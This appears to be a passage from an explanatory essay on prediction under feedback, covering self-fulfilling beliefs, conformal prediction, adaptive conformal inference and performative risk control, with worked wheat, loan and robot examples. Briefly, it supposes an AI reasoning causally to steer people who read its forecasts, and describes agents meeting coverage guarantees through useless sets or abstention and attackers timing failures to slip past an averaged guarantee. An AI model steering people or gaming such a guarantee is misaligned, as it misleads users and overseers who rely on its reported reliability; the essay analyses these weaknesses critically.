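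How a person should respond depends partly on their decision theory. Someone using an evidential theory judges each belief by how accurate it would be if they held it, so they choose the forecast with the highest expected score. Someone using a causal theory ignores facts that are merely correlated with the belief. If someone guessed Emily's beliefs yesterday and arranged the children accordingly, she cannot now change where they are, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that one version of causal theory then leads to a fixed point. But the children in Greaves's example respond to what Emily believes, so a causal theory also recommends taking the bribe. An AI system that reasoned causally could likewise steer people who read its forecasts.

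One reply is that beliefs should fit the world and should not be evaluated by their effects. On this view, Emily should ask which beliefs fit the facts as they stand. This is close to training that treats the outcome as given, and it rules out the bribe. Another reply is that the problem lies in how inaccuracy is added up. Replacing squared error with the log score is not enough to meet the objection, since Emily would still score better with a degree of belief of about 0.05 that the child is there than with certainty.

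The *Counterfactualism Handout* defends the norm of believing what would be likely if one believed it, which takes the effects of belief into account. Many philosophers prefer the norm of believing what is in fact likely given the evidence, and worry that the alternative permits bribes. But when the handout's norm is applied to one claim at a time, it does not permit Emily to deny that the child is there, because the denial would be false if she believed it. A belief that meets this norm is like a fixed-point forecast, which matches the probability of the outcome once the forecast is made.

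Like the fixed-point condition, a norm of choosing the most accurate belief may permit several incompatible beliefs. Suppose a climber's chance of making a jump equals her confidence that she will make it. Every degree of confidence then matches her chance of success. Expected squared error is lowest at 0 and at 1, so a concern for accuracy favours certainty but gives her no reason to prefer certainty of success to certainty of failure.

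## Coverage and risk guarantees when predictions change the data

Some forecasters promise a success rate instead of giving a probability for each event. A weather service might publish temperature ranges that contain the true temperature on 90% of days, and a bank might promise that its software wrongly approves at most 5% of applicants. Coverage is the share of cases in which the published range or set contains the true outcome. Standard methods can add such a guarantee to any model, but they rely on past data, so the guarantee can fail when people react to the predictions.

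### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into sets with a chosen coverage. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a model to one part of the past data.
2. Apply the model to the other part, the calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
3. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, find the 90th smallest error.
4. For a new case, publish every outcome within that distance of the model's prediction.

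The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that it therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its prediction sets are wide.

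The wheat market shows how a published range can break this assumption. The price was $12 minus half the price that farmers expected, and without a forecast it was $9. Suppose the weather adds or subtracts up to $1, with every amount equally likely. In the old records, 90% of prices are within $0.90 of $9, so an analyst publishes a range of $8.10 to $9.90. Farmers expect the middle of the range, $9, and plant more wheat. The price is now between $6.50 and $8.50, and only a fifth of these prices are in the published range.

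The next table shows what happens if the analyst keeps moving the range to the latest average price. The last row is the fixed point.

| Published range | Average price it produces | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $8.10 to $9.90 | $7.50 | 20% |
| $6.60 to $8.40 | $8.25 | 58% |
| $7.35 to $9.15 | $7.88 | 76% |
| $7.10 to $8.90 | $8.00 | 90% |

Robots that move among people face the same difficulty. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every change to a robot's policy changes how the people around it move, so calibration cases collected under the old policy no longer match those that arise under the new one.

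### Calibrating near the fixed point

Mahrous and Di Pietro aim for coverage on the data that a stable model produces. They retrain the model until it is close to stable, deploy it, and only then collect the calibration cases. Let L be a bound on how fast the data change with the model. For a yes-or-no event, L is the steepest slope of g. If the final model is within a distance ε of the stable one, coverage on the stable model's data is at most Lε below the target. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, coverage is at most one percentage point below the target.

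Feedback makes the stable model harder to locate. In the loan example, where g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a bank that estimates the constant 0.2 as 0.21 puts the fixed point at 0.42 instead of 0.4, which doubles the error. In general, feedback multiplies the error by 1/(1 − L). Since halving an error takes four times as much data, the data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², reaching 4 times as much as without feedback at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro advise weakening the link between predictions and decisions, because more data cannot restore a guarantee for every possible response.

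In another test, on real credit records with simulated applicants who manipulate their features, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target as manipulation increased. The proposed method's coverage stayed close to 90%, but it needed much wider ranges when manipulation was strong.

### Adjusting the sets after each miss

Gibbs and Candès's method, adaptive conformal inference, does not look for a stable model. It widens the next set after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Let m be the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and let mₜ be the working miss rate in round t. The method publishes the set that split conformal prediction would give for a miss rate of mₜ, and then updates

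mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + h(m − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and h is the step size.

Suppose the wheat analyst uses this rule with h = 0.1 but keeps the $9 forecast and the old errors fixed. A hit raises the working miss rate by 0.01, and a miss lowers it by 0.09.

| Year | Working miss rate | Published range | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | $8.10 to $9.90 | $7.40 | Miss |
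| 2 | 0.01 | $8.01 to $9.99 | $8.20 | Hit |
| 3 | 0.02 | $8.02 to $9.98 | $6.90 | Miss |
| 4 | −0.07 | Any price | $8.30 | Hit |

When the working miss rate is below zero, the prediction set must contain every possible outcome. The analyst will therefore publish "any price" for seven years, until the rate is back at zero. Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly re-estimating the model and its errors, which would make such sets much rarer here, but their guarantee holds whether or not the analyst does this.

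The proof is short. Below zero, the set contains everything, so it cannot miss and the working rate rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays between −h and 1 + h. It also equals its starting value plus h times the sum of all the differences m − eₜ, so this sum stays bounded however long the process runs. After T rounds, the observed miss rate differs from m by at most

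(the larger of m₁ and 1 − m₁, plus h) / (hT).

This argument does not depend on how the outcomes arise, so the guarantee holds even if people see each set and react to it, as with online calibration. But the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With a target of 0.1 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 181/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 18,100 rounds, or about 70 years of daily stock-market forecasts.

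The method can do much better than this bound. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well on all of them. A version without the updates failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. These experiments tested the method on markets that change over time, but not on markets that react to the forecasts.

A fixed step size also keeps the sets changing when conditions are steady, so later versions shrink the steps over time. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that controlling the average very tightly can make individual sets worse. Over 10,000 independent rounds, a perfect method with a 10% chance of missing each time will miss about 1,000 times, typically give or take 30. A method that has to stay within 5 of 1,000 must sometimes publish a set that is too wide or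 too narrow just to correct the count. They prove that this requirement slows learning only if the permitted deviation in the average miss rate shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

Adaptive conformal inference also requires feedback on whether each prediction set missed the true outcome, but a bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies methods that request only some outcomes, but it assumes that the sequence was chosen in advance, which excludes cases where people react to the predictions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows new cases to depend on the method's earlier decisions.

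### Performative risk control

An error rate can be correct on average over the long run and still be too high for long periods. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to keep the expected error within a limit at every deployment. The method starts from a threshold that is certain to be safe and relaxes it in steps.

Consider a bank whose software approves applicants with a risk score below a cut-off and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The risk to be limited is the share of all applicants whom the software approves and who then default. A cut-off of 0 is safe because the software then approves nobody. Each round has four steps:

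1. Use the current cut-off and collect new cases.
2. Calculate the risk that each higher cut-off would have had on those cases.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, and another equal to τ times the increase in the cut-off.
4. Move to the highest cut-off for which the total is within the limit, and stop once the moves become very small.

The margin with τ allows for the applicants' reaction. The number τ must be at least as large as the reaction bound, which is the most that a one-unit change in the cut-off could change the risk through its effect on the data.

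Suppose the bank gathers cases with a cut-off of w. Applying a cut-off of x to those cases gives a risk of x(0.1 + 0.1w). The risk rises with w because applicants learn to lower their scores as the software approves more people. On the first cases, with w = 0, a cut-off of 0.5 appears to have a risk of exactly 5%, which is the limit. Once the bank uses that cut-off, w is also 0.5 and the risk is 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%. With τ = 0.1 and enough data to ignore sampling error, the bank changes its cut-off more cautiously.

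| Round | New cut-off | Risk on the previous cases | Margin for the reaction | Risk once used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 3.13% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 4.17% | 0.83% | 4.44% |
| 3 | 0.357 | 4.76% | 0.24% | 4.85% |

Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every cut-off the bank uses has a true risk within the limit. The final risk is also no more than a chosen amount below the limit, so the bank is not needlessly strict. This holds because the sampling margin covers errors in measuring the old risk and the other margin the largest possible reaction. If there is too little data to guarantee both, the method returns the safe threshold.

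The guarantee depends on the reaction bound. If applicants reacted five times as strongly as in the example, the first move to 0.25 would produce a risk of 5.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "typically unknown" and suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a large enough τ.

The main experiment used credit records in which half the applicants had a serious delinquency. Simulated applicants lowered their scores by 0.3 whenever that was enough for approval. Each round used 2,000 cases. The risk limit was 30%, while approving everyone would have produced a risk of 50%. The method met its guarantee when τ was at least as large as the reaction bound, which was at most 1.38. It also kept the final risk within the limit for some smaller values, such as 0.5. A larger τ meant more rounds. The researchers could check the bound because they had invented the applicants' reaction,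 but a real bank couldn't check it.

Limiting a risk does not guarantee coverage for most risks, as Mahrous and Di Pietro object, but it does when the loss is 1 for every miss and 0 otherwise, because the risk is then the miss rate. The main remaining obstacle is that Li and colleagues' theorem requires the loss to change continuously with the threshold, so a user would have to smooth this 0-1 loss slightly.

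*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* uses a similar margin for robots, based on an assumed limit on how strongly others react to a change in the robot's policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, don't need that assumption because they study a narrower kind of feedback, in which an AI agent's policy changes but the environment doesn't react. Suppose a safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time, a new policy would take it 60% of the time, and the action breaks a rule one time in five. Reweighting the old records gives an expected violation rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% for the new policy. To keep that rate to 5%, the agent may take the action at most 25% of the time. If people start to exploit the agent once it takes the action more often, the old rate of one in five no longer applies.

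### Coverage as a safety claim

Suppose a company says that its AI agent makes serious errors in at most 5% of tasks and cites a guarantee of this kind. The figure is an average over tasks, so if 80% of tasks are easy and have an error rate of 1%, the other 20% can have an error rate of 21%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that averages can hide such differences in language models, and notes that exact coverage for every input is impossible without strong assumptions. The claim may also change the data, because users who believe it may give the agent more hard tasks. If hard tasks come to make up half the total, the overall error rate rises to 11%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind.

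An average over time can hide a run of failures. *CAS* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to an AI search agent whose policy keeps changing. With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, 1,800 hits in a row would raise the working miss rate from 0.1 to 1. The sets would then be so narrow that the method could miss 223 times in a row before it produced a set containing every possible outcome. The miss rate over the whole sequence would be 11%, close to the target. An attacker who could influence the outcomes might keep them easy to predict and then cause the failures when they would do the most damage.

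A method can also meet its target with useless sets. If in every ten rounds it publishes a set of all possible outcomes nine times and an empty set once, its coverage is exactly 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a method as a baseline. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose measuring how far coverage is from the target in each round and averaging those gaps. The useless method is off by 10 percentage points nine times and by 90 once, for an average gap of 18. But their algorithms assume independent data and so do not solve the problem of feedback.

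For AI agents, the equivalent of a useless set is often a refusal to answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) guarantees that a system either covers an acceptable answer or abstains, and states that this holds even for a system that never produces one. A company that reports coverage should therefore also report the size of its sets and how often the system abstains.

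Performative risk control avoids long runs of failures, but only if the reaction bound is right. A company could estimate the bound from pilot deployments, as Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest, but the bound must hold at every threshold the method might use, and a pilot covers only a few. In the bank's case, applicants might hardly react until the software approves enough people that someone starts selling a guide to beating it. To be honest about safety, a company would need to state the bound it assumed and the evidence for it.

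None of these guarantees shows that the system's effects are acceptable. The cancer centre that withdrew useful radiotherapy could publish survival ranges with 90% coverage throughout. A hospital couldn't fix this by using performative risk control to limit the death rate, because the method needs a threshold at which the loss is certainly zero, and no rule for choosing whom to treat prevents every death. The calculation on old cases would not help either, because recalculating with a different threshold doesn't change the recorded deaths.
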